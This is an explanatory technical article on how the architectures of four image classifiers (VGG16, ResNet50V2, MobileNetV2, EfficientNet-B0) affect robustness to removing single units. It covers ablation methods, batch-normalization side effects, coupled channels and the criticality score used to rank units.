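# How network architecture affects robustness to removing single units

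## Four families of image classifier and what counts as a unit

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and gives a probability to each class on a fixed list, such as "mountain bike" or "street sign". Many classifiers are convolutional neural networks, which pass the picture through a series of layers. Each layer holds many small pattern detectors that run side by side, and each detector produces one *channel* of output. A trained network has thousands of channels. Switching off just one may leave the prediction unchanged or ruin it, and the outcome may depend on how the designers connected the layers.

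Several groups have reasons to study what happens when single units are removed. Safety engineers look for single points of failure, components whose failure alone can bring down a system. *Neural Criticality* (Diviš and Hrúz, 2021), which compares the four networks described below, is motivated by car safety. The standard ISO 26262 and its extension SOTIF (ISO/PAS 21448, on the safety of the intended functionality) require comprehensive knowledge of a system, but neither defines a way to validate a neural network. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what the parts of a trained network compute, switch parts off to check whether a part that detects a feature affects the network's answer. People who prune networks, permanently deleting parts to make them smaller, need to know which parts they can spare.

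### Filters, channels and units

A colour picture enters the network as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. A convolutional layer slides a small window across the grids. At each position, it multiplies the numbers under the window by the same set of weights and adds up the products. This set of weights, which training adjusts, is a *filter*. The grid of sums it produces is a *channel*, with high values wherever the picture matches the filter's pattern. Celeghin, Borriero and colleagues (2023), in *Convolutional neural networks for vision neuroscience*, contrast convolutional layers with fully connected layers, where every neuron takes input from every neuron in the layer before.

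Later layers do the same to the channels of the layer before. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2017), in *Squeeze-and-Excitation Networks*, write the output of filter number $c$ as

$$u_c = \sum_{s=1}^{C'} v_c^s * x^s$$

where $x^s$ is one of the $C'$ incoming channels, $v_c^s$ is the slice of the filter that acts on that channel, and $*$ stands for convolution. An ordinary filter therefore spans all the incoming channels and yields exactly one outgoing channel. Filter and channel come in pairs, and a *unit* is such a pair: one output channel of a convolutional layer, together with the filter that computes it. Diviš and Hrúz call the same thing a neuron.

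Most convolutions are next to a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. At the end of the network, softmax turns the final scores into probabilities that add up to one. The network's *confidence* in a class is the probability for that class.

Three of the four networks also contain batch normalization, which Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced to speed up training. The step takes each channel separately, subtracts its mean $\mu$, divides by its standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale $\gamma$ and a learned shift $\beta$:

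$$y = \gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}} + \beta$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. During training, the mean and variance come from the current batch of images. After training, they are fixed numbers stored with the network, so the step reduces to one multiplication and one addition per channel. Because of the addition, a filter full of zeros can still give a channel with nonzero values. Unlike the other networks, the original VGG16 has no batch normalization, and it predates Ioffe and Szegedy's paper by several months, although Diviš and Hrúz list a batch normalization layer among its parts.

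### VGG16: each layer feeds the next

In *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, Simonyan and Zisserman (2014) built VGG16 by repeating a layer of 3×3 filters followed by a ReLU. After every two or three such layers, a pooling step keeps the largest value in each 2×2 patch, which halves the height and width of the grids. VGG16 has thirteen convolutional layers: two with 64 units each, two with 128, three with 256 and six with 512. Three fully connected layers then turn the last grids into scores for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs on which all four networks trained.

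In VGG16, an early unit can affect the output only through all the layers after it. The network is also very large, with 138 million weights, but about three quarters of them are in the first fully connected layer, which contains no units in the sense used here.

### ResNet50V2: each block adds to its input

Stacking more layers helps only up to a point. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, found that a plain network of 34 layers misclassified slightly more ImageNet pictures than one of 18 layers (28.54% against 27.94%), and did worse even on the pictures it had trained on. They addressed this by adding *shortcuts*, connections that carry a block's input past the block's layers and add it to their output. If the layers compute $F(x)$ from the input $x$, the block returns $F(x) + x$. Shortcuts cut the 34-layer network's error to 25.03% without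 adding any weights.

ResNet50V2 uses a revised block from He, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*. A typical early block receives 256 channels. It normalizes them, applies a ReLU, and compresses them to 64 with a 1×1 convolution, whose filters mix channels at a single pixel. After another normalization and ReLU, a 3×3 convolution makes 64 new channels. After a third normalization and ReLU, a final 1×1 convolution expands these to 256 channels, which the block adds to its input. The 2015 version applied one more ReLU after the addition, but the revision moved it so that the sum reaches the next block unchanged.

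Over many blocks the additions pile up:

$$x_L = x_l + \sum_{i=l}^{L-1} F(x_i)$$

In a residual network, the output of a late block is the output of an early one plus one term for each block in between. In a plain network, the output is roughly a long product of weight matrices, so no intact copy of the early signal remains. The sum in a residual network gives some reason to expect it to tolerate losing a unit, because the other terms are still there. But every later block computes its own term from the altered sum, so the loss can change those terms too.

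The formula also does not hold exactly at the few blocks where the number of channels changes. Addition requires equal widths, so the shortcut in these blocks has its own 1×1 convolution. These convolutions also contain units, whose outputs pass to the following blocks. Kaiming He and colleagues call this connection a projection shortcut, which is different from the projection layer in MobileNetV2.

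### MobileNetV2: expand, filter, project

*MobileNetV2* (Sandler, Howard and colleagues, 2018) presents a network designed to run on phones. An ordinary 3×3 convolution combines neighbouring pixels and mixes channels in a single operation, which takes a lot of computation. A depthwise-separable convolution does this in two steps. A *depthwise* layer applies a separate 3×3 filter to each channel, and a 1×1 convolution then mixes the channels. For a layer with $d$ channels in and out, on a grid of $h \times w$ pixels with filters of size $k$, this reduces the number of multiply-adds from $hwd^2k^2$ to $hwd(k^2+d)$. With 3×3 filters, that is eight to nine times fewer.

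A MobileNetV2 block has three steps:

1. A 1×1 convolution expands the incoming channels sixfold, and a ReLU capped at 6 follows.
2. A depthwise 3×3 convolution filters each expanded channel separately, with the same kind of ReLU after it.
3. A 1×1 convolution, the *projection layer*, compresses the many channels back into a few. It has batch normalization but no ReLU, as PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.mobilenetv2* confirms.

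*A Survey of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) describes the MobileNetV2 block as a residual block with the order of compression and expansion reversed. A ResNet block compresses, convolves and then expands, whereas a MobileNetV2 block expands first and compresses last, so its shortcuts join the narrow layers instead of the wide ones.

Sandler and colleagues left out the last ReLU to avoid losing information. They argue that when a ReLU sets a channel to zero, the information in that channel is lost, though in a layer with many channels the others may still preserve it. A narrow layer has less room for such duplication. They found that putting non-linear steps into the narrow layers lowered accuracy by several percent. They also describe the narrow layers as holding all the necessary information, and the expansion as little more than an implementation detail. This evidence doesn't directly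 test switching units off, but it suggests that a missing channel would be hardest to replace in the narrow layers.

The narrowest point comes almost at once. The first convolution has 32 units, and the first block, which skips the expansion step, projects them down to 16. The next block expands 16 channels to 96 and projects those to 24. Neither block has a shortcut. *A Survey of Modern Deep Learning based Object Detection Models* (2021) notes that MobileNetV2 uses shortcuts only at stride 1, that is, where a block keeps the height and width of its grids. The number of channels has to match as well, which rules out the first block. Everything that later layers receive about the picture has therefore passed through 16 channels and then through 24. In the whole network 10 blocks out of 17 meet both conditions. (Sandler and colleagues' text gives 19 blocks, but their own layer table adds up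 to 17.)

### EfficientNet-B0: the same block with a gate

*EfficientNet* (Tan and Le, 2019) introduced the B0 network, which came from an automatic search that scored candidate designs on accuracy and amount of computation. Its main block is the one from MobileNetV2, with 5×5 depthwise filters instead of 3×3 in some stages. The block also includes squeeze-and-excitation, the gate that Hu, Shen and colleagues proposed in 2017.

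The gate takes the average of each channel over all its pixels, which leaves one number per channel. Two small fully connected layers, with a ReLU between them, turn this list of averages $z$ into a list of multipliers $s$:

$$s = \mathrm{sigmoid}\big(W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 z)\big)$$

The gate scales each channel by its own multiplier, which the sigmoid keeps between 0 and 1. In the EfficientNet code on Docs.rs, a Rust documentation site, the gate sits between the depthwise filter and the projection. Each multiplier depends on the averages of all the channels, so switching off one unit ahead of the gate can also change the strength of every other channel in the layer. None of the other three networks has such a route. The same code allows a shortcut only where the stride is 1 and the widths match, which is true of 9 of B0's 16 blocks.

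### Early widths and the size of a unit

The table lists the number of units in each of the first layers, in order, with projection layers in bold. The totals follow from the layer tables in the original papers and leave out the convolutions on ResNet's shortcuts and the small layers inside EfficientNet's gates. The weights and accuracies come from Keras, a software library that distributes trained copies of all four, and apply to its own versions.

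| Network | First layer | Layers that follow | Units in total | Weights (millions) | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 64 | 64, 128, 128, 256 | 4,224 | 138.4 | 71.3% |
| ResNet50V2 | 64 | 64, 64, 256 | 22,720 | 25.6 | 76.0% |
| MobileNetV2 | 32 | 32, **16**, 96, 96, **24** | 17,056 | 3.5 | 71.3% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 32 | 32, **16**, 96, 96, **24** | 21,008 | 5.3 | 77.1% |

VGG16 and MobileNetV2 are equally accurate, which makes them easier to compare, but MobileNetV2 has four times as many units and a fortieth of the weights. Only about 9% of its units (1,504) belong to projection layers, so an average over the whole network could hide poor robustness in those layers.

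Units also differ in how many weights they have and how much of their layer they make up. A filter in VGG16's last layers has 4,608 weights, while a depthwise filter has nine. Each unit in VGG16's last layers is one of 512, or 0.2% of the layer, while each unit in MobileNetV2's first projection layer is one of 16, or 6%. Some units are not separate in practice, because a depthwise filter takes its input from a single expanded channel, and silencing either the filter or the expansion unit that feeds it cuts the same path.

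### What a comparison of the four can isolate

The four networks are closer to a nested series than to four values of one variable. ResNet50V2 has shortcuts, MobileNetV2 has shortcuts and depthwise-separable convolutions, and EfficientNet-B0 has both of these and the gate. If MobileNetV2 is more fragile than ResNet50V2, a lack of shortcuts cannot be the whole explanation, because MobileNetV2 has them. Possible explanations still include the position of the shortcuts, the narrow layers they connect and the blocks that lack them.

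VGG16 and ResNet50V2 also differ in several ways at once. ResNet50V2 has shortcuts, but it also has batch normalization, 1×1 convolutions and about three times the depth. A better test of shortcuts would compare networks that differ only in whether they have them. He and colleagues trained such pairs in 2015, one pair with 18 layers and one with 34.

Compound scaling needs separate treatment, because it is a rule for enlarging a network and adds no new kind of connection. Designers had usually made networks bigger in one dimension at a time, with more layers, more channels per layer or larger input pictures. Tan and Le enlarge all three together, under the control of a single number $\phi$:

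$$\text{depth} = \alpha^\phi,\quad \text{width} = \beta^\phi,\quad \text{resolution} = \gamma^\phi,\qquad \alpha\beta^2\gamma^2 \approx 2$$

Doubling the depth doubles the computation, while doubling the width or the resolution quadruples it, which is why $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are squared in the constraint. Under this constraint, increasing $\phi$ by one roughly doubles the total computation. A small search on B0 gave $\alpha = 1.2$, $\beta = 1.1$ and $\gamma = 1.15$. Tan and Le then fixed these values and increased $\phi$ to produce the larger networks B1 to B7. The same method also improved the accuracy of MobileNets and ResNet.

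B0 is the starting point, where $\phi = 0$ and all three multipliers equal one. An experiment on B0 alone, such as the one Diviš and Hrúz ran, tests a MobileNetV2-style block with a gate but not compound scaling. The effect of scaling is hard to predict. At $\phi = 3$ the rule makes a network about 1.7 times as deep but only 1.3 times as wide, so a 16-channel projection layer would grow to about 21 channels before rounding, with many more blocks after it. Keras also distributes trained copies of B1 to B7, so anyone could measure the effect without training a network.

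## Removing a unit the same way in every network

Different ways of switching off a unit can give different results for the same unit, so a fair comparison of VGG16 with MobileNetV2 needs a method that does the same thing in both. Setting a filter's weights to zero is the simplest method, but because of batch normalization it doesn't have the same effect in both networks.

### What to put in place of the channel

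The next layer needs a number at every position of the removed unit's channel, so the experimenter must choose a replacement value. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, argue that this value should not depend on the input image. They also warn that a value the unit rarely takes would probably do drastic harm by itself. The measured damage can therefore come from the unusual value as well as from the loss of the unit's information, and only the loss of information reflects the unit's importance.

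Zeroing a filter's weights changes only that filter and leaves the rest of the network as it was. Diviš and Hrúz used this method on all four networks. Using it to silence a unit assumes that an all-zero filter produces an all-zero channel.

Zeroing the activation edits the channel itself. Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, did this by adding masking layers to VGG16, MobileNetV2, ResNet101 and the older AlexNet. This assumes that zero means "nothing detected", which is reasonable after a ReLU, but elsewhere zero has no special meaning. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), a study of language models, calls it an arbitrary value that there is no reason to treat as neutral. *Circuit Breaking* (2023) says that an unusual zero can act as a strong signal to the next component.

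Many researchers instead use the channel's mean output over a set of inputs. *Circuit Breaking* defends the mean as the best general estimate of a value that the next component cannot access. But the mean can also be an unusual value for the unit. A unit that outputs 0 on nine pictures out of ten and 10 on the tenth has a mean of 1, which it never outputs.

Two other methods also use a constant. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024) proposes the unit's most common value, and *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) searches for the constant that minimizes the network's error. If that search succeeds, the remaining damage isn't due to a badly chosen constant, but the search has to be repeated for every unit.

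Resampling replaces the unit's value with its value on a different input. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) describes an easy way to do this: run a batch of 25 inputs and shift the unit's activations along the batch, so that each input gets another input's values. Every replacement is a value the unit really produces. It may still clash with the current input, and the result depends on which input supplied it, so the experimenter has to average over several.

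Physical deletion shrinks the network by removing the filter, its bias or batch-normalization entries, and the matching input slice of every filter in the next layer (*ResRep*, 2020). If a channel feeds only the next convolution, deleting it has the same effect as feeding that convolution zeros, because a channel of zeros adds nothing to the sum. Deletion therefore relies on the same assumption about zero as activation-zeroing.

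### What comparisons of the methods found

Morcos and colleagues compared setting removed units to zero with setting them to their mean activation, in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes. As they removed more units, they found that setting them to zero did significantly less damage. They computed a separate mean for each position in a channel, so a removed channel still held a blurred average of its activation pattern.

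*Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports the opposite for transformers, the networks behind language models. The study looked for a small set of components that could do a task alone. When it replaced the other components' outputs with zeros, it had to keep more components to maintain good performance. Its explanation is that every component of a transformer adds its output to one running sum, so zeroing an irrelevant component can push later components outside their normal range.

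Both results could be right. Suppose a channel's values follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 1.2. A ReLU turns 40% of them into exact zeros and raises the mean to 0.64. Zero is then the channel's most common value, and the later layers rarely receive 0.64 at every pixel. A channel without a ReLU doesn't have this concentration of zeros. In ResNet50V2, MobileNetV2 and EfficientNet-B0, the convolution that ends each block has no ReLU of its own, and most of these convolutions add their output to a running sum, much as a transformer's components do. The CIFAR-10 result may therefore apply to VGG16 but fail in the layers that distinguish the other three networks from it.

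The removal method sometimes makes little difference. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) replaced the activations of the 0.1% of neurons most important to a task in each of six language models with activations from an altered version of the problem. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9% on tasks of the same kind and 2.5% on other kinds, and results were similar when they used means or zeros instead. A change of method can more easily alter a ranking of single units whose effects are mostly tiny than a tenfold difference between selected groups. None of these comparisons covers the four image classifiers.

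### Why a zeroed filter can still send a signal

A convolution without a bias outputs zero everywhere once all its weights are zero. With zero as its input, the batch-normalization formula gives (counting the small constant $\epsilon$ as part of $\sigma$):

$$y = \gamma\,\frac{0-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta = \beta - \frac{\gamma\mu}{\sigma}$$

The channel has this value at every pixel of every picture. It carries no information, but it isn't silent.

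If a channel has $\gamma = 1.2$, $\beta = 0.3$, $\mu = 2.0$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, zeroing its filter sets every pixel of its output after batch normalization to $0.3 - 1.2 \times 2.0 / 0.5 = -4.5$. *Operation-Aware Soft Channel Pruning using Differentiable Masks* (2020) assumes that a channel's output after batch normalization follows a normal distribution with mean $\beta$ and variance $\gamma^2$, which here means a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 1.2. Under this assumption, −4.5 is four standard deviations below the mean, and only about one value in 30,000 would be that low in normal use.

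The factor of four is $\mu/\sigma$, because $\gamma$ and $\beta$ cancel out when the shift is measured in the channel's own standard deviations. Anyone with the trained network can calculate this ratio for each unit from two stored numbers. Little in training keeps $\mu$ small, because batch normalization subtracts it, so a large $\mu$ has no effect until someone zeroes the filter. Ioffe and Szegedy pointed out that the same subtraction cancels a convolution's own bias, which makes that bias useless before batch normalization.

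The input to the next layer depends on the step after batch normalization. The table shows the result for the example channel under three edits and three possible next steps. Where MobileNetV2 has a ReLU, EfficientNet uses Swish, which multiplies a number by its sigmoid.

| Edit | After batch normalization | After a ReLU | After swish | In a linear projection layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set the filter's weights to 0 | −4.5 | 0 | −0.05 | −4.5 |
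| Set $\gamma$ to 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.17 | 0.3 |
| Set $\gamma$ and $\beta$ to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In this example, weight-zeroing and activation-zeroing give the same result if a ReLU follows. A projection layer has no ReLU, so the −4.5 passes to the next layer unchanged. If a filter in that next layer gives this channel a weight of 0.5, its sum shifts by 2.4 from its usual level, whereas activation-zeroing would shift it by only 0.15. The next batch normalization doesn't correct the shift, because it subtracts a mean stored during training.

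A ReLU sets the constant to zero only when the constant is negative. With $\mu = -2.0$ and the other numbers the same, the constant is 5.1, which passes unchanged through both an ordinary ReLU and MobileNetV2's version, which is capped at 6.

*Rethinking the Smaller-Norm-Less-Informative Assumption in Channel Pruning of Convolution Layers* (2018) notes that setting a channel's batch-norm scale $\gamma$ to zero turns the channel into the constant $\beta$. In a projection layer, $\beta$ is also the channel's mean, so this edit is a useful way to do mean replacement without running any images through the network. Before a ReLU, the edit doesn't give the correct mean. For a channel with $\beta = 0.3$ whose mean after the ReLU is 0.64, it passes on 0.3.

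Programs that speed up a finished network often merge each batch normalization into the convolution before it, a step that *Holistic Filter Pruning for Efficient Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes. The same problem remains after merging, so to silence a merged filter, the experimenter has to zero its bias as well as its weights. *Breaking Batch Normalization for better explainability of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) gives the merged bias as $\beta + \gamma(b-\mu)/\sigma$, where $b$ is the convolution's original bias. With $b = 0$, this is the same constant as before merging.

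### Which layers of the four networks are exposed

The Keras source code lists each network's layers in order, so one can work out what each zeroed filter would pass on. The table uses the Keras layer names for ResNet50V2. In each block, `_1_conv` reduces the number of channels, `_2_conv` is the 3×3 convolution, and `_3_conv` increases the number of channels. `_0_conv` is on the shortcut in blocks where the width changes.

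| Network and layers | Bias | Batch normalization directly after | Next step | What a zeroed filter sends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, all layers | yes | no | ReLU | its bias, or 0 if the bias is negative |
| ResNet50V2, first layer | yes | no | max pooling | its bias |
| ResNet50V2, `_1_conv` and `_2_conv` | no | yes | ReLU | the constant, or 0 if it is negative |
| ResNet50V2, `_3_conv` and `_0_conv` | yes | no | addition | its bias |
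| MobileNetV2, all but projection | no | yes | ReLU capped at 6 | the constant, cut to between 0 and 6 |
| MobileNetV2, projection | no | yes | addition or next block | the whole constant |
| EfficientNet-B0, all but projection | no | yes | swish | the constant after swish |
| EfficientNet-B0, projection | no | yes | addition or next block | the whole constant |

Hayne and colleagues describe their VGG16 as using batch normalization, but they downloaded it from Keras, whose version has none. ResNet50V2's blocks open with batch normalization and a ReLU both in the current Keras code and in an older version from the archive of Debian, a Linux distribution, so this design is not a recent change. The small layers inside EfficientNet's gates, which the table leaves out, have biases and no batch normalization in the Keras code. Zeroing a filter in a gate's last layer fixes one channel's multiplier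 at the sigmoid of the filter's bias, so a bias of zero would halve that channel instead of switching it off.

Weight-zeroing may therefore disrupt MobileNetV2 and EfficientNet-B0 more than VGG16. In their projection layers it can add a large constant that no ReLU limits, while in VGG16 it leaves at most a positive bias. This is an inference from the code, not a published finding. The size of the effect depends on the stored values of $\mu$ and $\sigma$ in 1,504 projection units of MobileNetV2 and 1,808 of EfficientNet-B0. If $\mu$ is close to zero in most of them, the constant is close to the channel's normal mean and the problem is small. Reading these values from the published weights would settle the question without running the networks on any images.

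The effect of zeroing a unit is harder to predict in ResNet50V2. About two thirds of its units (15,104 of 22,720) are in `_3_conv` layers, where a filter with zeroed weights outputs only its bias, so weight-zeroing and activation-zeroing differ only by that bias. But the channel's normal mean could be far from either value, and no batch normalization directly after the layer stores that mean. The shift from the mean is also added to other terms, so it could matter less than in the early MobileNetV2 blocks that have no shortcut.

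The same mistake is easy to make with activations, for example by multiplying the output of every Keras convolutional layer by a mask. In VGG16 that layer includes the ReLU, so the mask sets the unit's output to zero. In MobileNetV2 the layer ends before batch normalization, which then turns the zero into the constant $\beta - \gamma\mu/\sigma$, as happens with weight-zeroing.

### Channels that cannot go alone

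Shortcuts complicate physical deletion, because addition requires equal widths. In ResNet50V2's third group of blocks, the running sum has 1,024 channels. Seven filters contribute to each channel, one on the shortcut of the group's first block and one at the end of each of its six blocks. If only one of the seven were deleted, the network would have to add 1,023 channels to 1,024. All seven have to be deleted together, along with the matching batch-normalization entries and input slices in every layer that uses the sum. Channels tied together like this are called *coupled*.

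In MobileNetV2, projection layers of equal width with shortcuts between them form such groups. For example, the outputs of the four blocks with 64 output channels are added together, so deleting one channel of the sum means removing four filters, one from each block's projection layer. Only the first projection layer, with 16 units, and the last, with 320, are outside these groups, so the other 1,168 projection units can't be removed individually. EfficientNet-B0 also has only 336 ungrouped projection units, in layers of the same two widths.

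Physically deleting one channel therefore removes one unit in VGG16, up to four in MobileNetV2 and EfficientNet-B0, and up to seven in ResNet50V2. Counting each deletion as one removal would favour VGG16 in a comparison. Replacing activations avoids this, because the experimenter can hold one block's contribution to the sum constant without changing the others.

Even when the experimenter removes the whole coupled group, its channel can still contribute to later blocks if it is only set to zero. Each later block of ResNet50V2 begins by normalizing the running sum, which turns the zero into another constant of the form $\beta - \gamma\mu/\sigma$, and the ReLU that follows passes this constant on if it is positive. To match a physical deletion, the experimenter has to set the channel to zero after that ReLU, in every block that takes the sum as input.

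In MobileNetV2, each expansion channel feeds its own depthwise filter, so deleting a channel means removing both, along with the matching slice of the projection layer. In EfficientNet-B0, the channel's entries in the gate must also be removed. If only the expansion channel is zeroed, the depthwise filter receives zeros and the batch normalization after it still outputs a constant.

In MobileNetV2, 14,272 of the 17,056 units belong to one of these pairs, including the 32 units of the first layer, which feed 32 depthwise filters directly. An average over all units therefore counts most of the paths through the network twice.

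### A procedure for all four networks

1. Load the trained networks and prepare the pictures separately for each one. Keras gives VGG16 pictures with the colour order reversed and each colour centred on zero, while MobileNetV2's code scales pixels to between −1 and 1. Check that each network reaches its published accuracy before removing anything.

2. Run the networks in inference mode, so that batch normalization uses its stored statistics. As *Batch Normalization Biases Residual Blocks Towards the Identity Function in Deep Networks* (2020) explains, this keeps each prediction independent of the other pictures in the batch. In training mode the step would recalculate the mean from the edited channel, and a zeroed filter would give $\beta$ instead of the constant above.

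3. List the units of every convolutional layer. Keep ResNet50V2's shortcut convolutions in a separate list, leave out the layers inside EfficientNet's gates, and note which expansion and depthwise units form pairs.

4. Choose where to edit each channel. If the layer has a ReLU or swish before the next convolution or addition, edit after it. In projection layers, edit after batch normalization and before any addition. For ResNet50V2's `_3_conv` and `_0_conv`, edit the convolution's output before the addition, and for its first layer, edit the output before max pooling.

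5. Measure each channel's mean at that same point, on a few thousand pictures that are not in the test set. Use one number per channel, averaged over pictures and pixels, so that the replacement holds no trace of a picture.

6. Replace one channel with its mean, run the test pictures and save the probabilities for all 1,000 classes. Restore the channel before moving on to the next unit.

7. Repeat the whole run with zeros. If two networks change places, their order depends on the method and says little about their design. Where the two runs disagree about a unit, resample it from several other pictures.

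8. Test the code on a few units. A mask that removes nothing must leave every probability unchanged, and an edited channel must hold exactly the intended value. Then zero the weights of some projection filters and compare the damage with that from mean replacement, which gives a direct measurement of how much harm the leftover constant does.

The four networks have 65,008 units, not counting the shortcut convolutions. Testing one method on 1,000 pictures therefore takes about 65 million runs, though many of them can start partway through the network. Removing a unit can't change anything in the layers before it, so the program can save those layers' outputs once for each picture and reuse them.

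## Scoring one removal and measuring how concentrated the effects are

After a removal, the experimenter has two sets of class probabilities for each picture, one from the intact network and one from the damaged one. A score reduces the difference between them to a single number. Diviš and Hrúz call their score *criticality*. They modelled it on Software Criticality Analysis, which identifies the modules of a car's software whose failure alone could be fatal.

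### Criticality, case by case

Let $p$ be the intact network's confidence in the correct class. In the damaged network, let $p'$ be the confidence in the correct class and $q'$ the confidence in the strongest rival. The criticality of the removed unit for that picture is

$$
c = \begin{cases}
p - p' & \text{if } p - p' \ge \tau \\[4pt]
\dfrac{1}{1-q'} & \text{if } p' \le q' \text{ and } q' < 0.5 \\[6pt]
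2 & \text{if } p' \le q' \text{ and } q' \ge 0.5 \\[4pt]
0 & \text{otherwise}
\end{cases}
$$

The threshold $\tau$ sets how far confidence must fall before the fall counts. If the network still picks the correct class, the score is the confidence it lost. If it picks another class, the score is $1/(1-q')$, where $q'$ is its confidence in that class. This fraction is never below 1, so a misclassification always scores higher than a loss of confidence alone. Without a limit, a confidence of 0.99 in the wrong class would give a score of 100. Early experiments did produce scores with several digits, so Diviš and Hrúz capped the score at 2, the fraction's value at $q' = 0.5$.

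If removing a unit raises the confidence in the correct class, a separate rule gives it the negative score $p - p'$. The unit is then anti-critical for that class, though it may still be critical for another. This rule applies only when the threshold $\tau$ is 0, as it is in all their experiments. For real use, they expect a hazard and risk assessment to justify the threshold, which would probably be above zero.

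Take a picture that the intact network classifies correctly with a confidence of 0.90:

- If the confidence falls to 0.85 and the class stays the same, the score is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05.
- If a rival wins with a confidence of 0.40, the score is 1/(1 − 0.40) = 1.67.
- If a rival wins with a confidence of 0.55, the score is 2.
- If the confidence rises to 0.93, the score is 0.90 − 0.93 = −0.03.

The algorithm runs the intact network on a picture and stores the result. Then, for each unit in each layer, it zeroes the unit's weights, runs the picture again and computes the score. For $N$ pictures and $K$ units, this takes $N(K+1)$ forward passes, each of which is one run of the network on one picture. Diviš and Hrúz used 150 pictures for each of two classes, so one class takes 633,750 passes in VGG16 and about 2.6 million in MobileNetV2. The total for all four networks and both classes is about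 19.5 million passes, excluding ResNet50V2's shortcut convolutions and the layers inside EfficientNet's gates.

### Overlapping cases and a jump

The formula's cases overlap as printed. If confidence in the correct class starts at 0.90 and another class ranks highest after the removal with 0.40, confidence in the correct class is now at most 0.40, so it has fallen by at least 0.50. That also satisfies the condition in the top line, so the formula gives the same picture two scores, one of at least 0.50 and one of 1.67.

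Reading the lines from top to bottom doesn't resolve the overlap. Diviš and Hrúz used only pictures with a confidence above 0.8, and another class can score higher than the correct one only if that confidence falls to 0.5 or below. With $\tau = 0$, the top line would therefore apply to every misclassification, and no score could exceed 1. But they report units with scores above 1, so their program presumably checks for misclassification first. Their poster has the same overlapping cases. Adding the condition $p' > q'$ to the top line removes the overlap. The last line also conflicts with the rule for anti-critical units, because at $\tau = 0$ it gives zero to any picture whose confidence rose.

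The other defect is that the score jumps when the predicted class changes. If the correct class ends at 0.41 and the rival at 0.40, the score is 0.49. If the two values are swapped, it is 1.69, so moving one hundredth of the probability more than triples the score. Diviš and Hrúz added the jump deliberately to make units that can change the class stand out, but it has a large effect on averages. A unit that scores 2 on one picture out of 150 and 0 on the others has a mean score of 0.013, the same as a unit that lowers the confidence by 0.013 on every picture.

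Once the predicted class has changed, a larger drop in the correct class's probability can also get a lower score. If that probability falls from 0.90 to 0.09 and another class is predicted at 0.10, the score is 1.11. If it falls only to 0.45 and another class is predicted at 0.46, the score is 1.85. This makes sense if a confident wrong answer is more dangerous than a less confident one, but criticality then no longer measures how far the correct class's probability fell.

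Diviš and Hrúz give the score's range as 0 to 2 where they define the function and as −1 to 2 in their conclusion, where they include anti-critical units. But they chose pictures with starting confidences above 0.8, so no picture can score below −0.2. The score for removing a unit can therefore go ten times as far in the harmful direction as in the helpful one.

### Accuracy, changed predictions and loss

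Accuracy drop is the simplest alternative, but it ignores any damage that doesn't change a prediction. If removing a unit lowers the probability of the correct class from 0.90 to 0.60 on every picture, the accuracy drop is zero. The measure is also coarse, since each picture in a set of 150 is worth 0.67 percentage points. Gains also cancel losses, so accuracy stays the same if a removal corrects five predictions and spoils five others.

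The share of pictures that get a new predicted class avoids that cancellation, because it would count all ten. It also doesn't require correct labels. Like accuracy, though, it misses any change in the output that leaves the predicted class the same.

Training minimizes the loss, which for one picture is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives the correct class. A removal that changes this probability to $p'$ increases the loss by $\ln(p/p')$. The loss changes whenever $p$ does, and it doesn't jump when the predicted class changes. It also has no upper limit, so a few pictures can dominate the average. If $p$ falls from 0.90 to 0.001 for one picture, the loss rises by 6.8, as much as the total rise from 119 pictures falling from 0.90 to 0.85.

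The table applies criticality (with misclassification checked first), loss and changed predictions to the same picture, which starts at 0.90.

| Correct class after removal | Strongest rival | Criticality | Loss increase | Class changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.93 | 0.05 | −0.03 | −0.03 | no |
| 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.06 | no |
| 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.79 | no |
| 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.69 | 0.81 | yes |
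| 0.30 | 0.40 | 1.67 | 1.10 | yes |
| 0.20 | 0.55 | 2 | 1.50 | yes |

*HarDNN* (2020) compares two scores for single channels, changed predictions and loss. The experiments injected errors into channels instead of switching them off, using 64 to 12,288 errors per channel in AlexNet. With enough errors, both scores gave similar estimates of each channel's relative vulnerability, but loss needed far fewer errors. In ResNet50, the loss estimates from 256 errors per channel were within 0.002 of those from 2,048. An error that leaves the prediction unchanged still changes the loss, so each run gives more information. For networks with thousands of units and mostly small effects, ranking units by loss therefore takes less compute, though changed predictions are easier to interpret.

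Researchers who study language models often also use KL divergence, which measures how much the full set of output probabilities changes and needs no labels. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) used both loss and KL divergence on groups of neurons, and the same group mattered more by both measures. In *Neural Criticality Metric for Object Detection Deep Neural Networks*, Diviš, Schuster and Hrúz (2022) extended criticality to networks that locate objects as well as name them, and found that removing one neuron can significantly raise or lower precision.

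### From single scores to concentration

Averaging over pictures gives each unit one score. The next step is to check whether a few units account for most of the total. The mean across units can't show this, because a network with many small scores can have the same mean as one with a single large score.

The *maximum* is the highest score of any unit. It is the natural measure for a safety engineer who wants to know how much damage a single failure can do. The *top-k share* is the sum of the $k$ highest scores divided by the sum of all scores.

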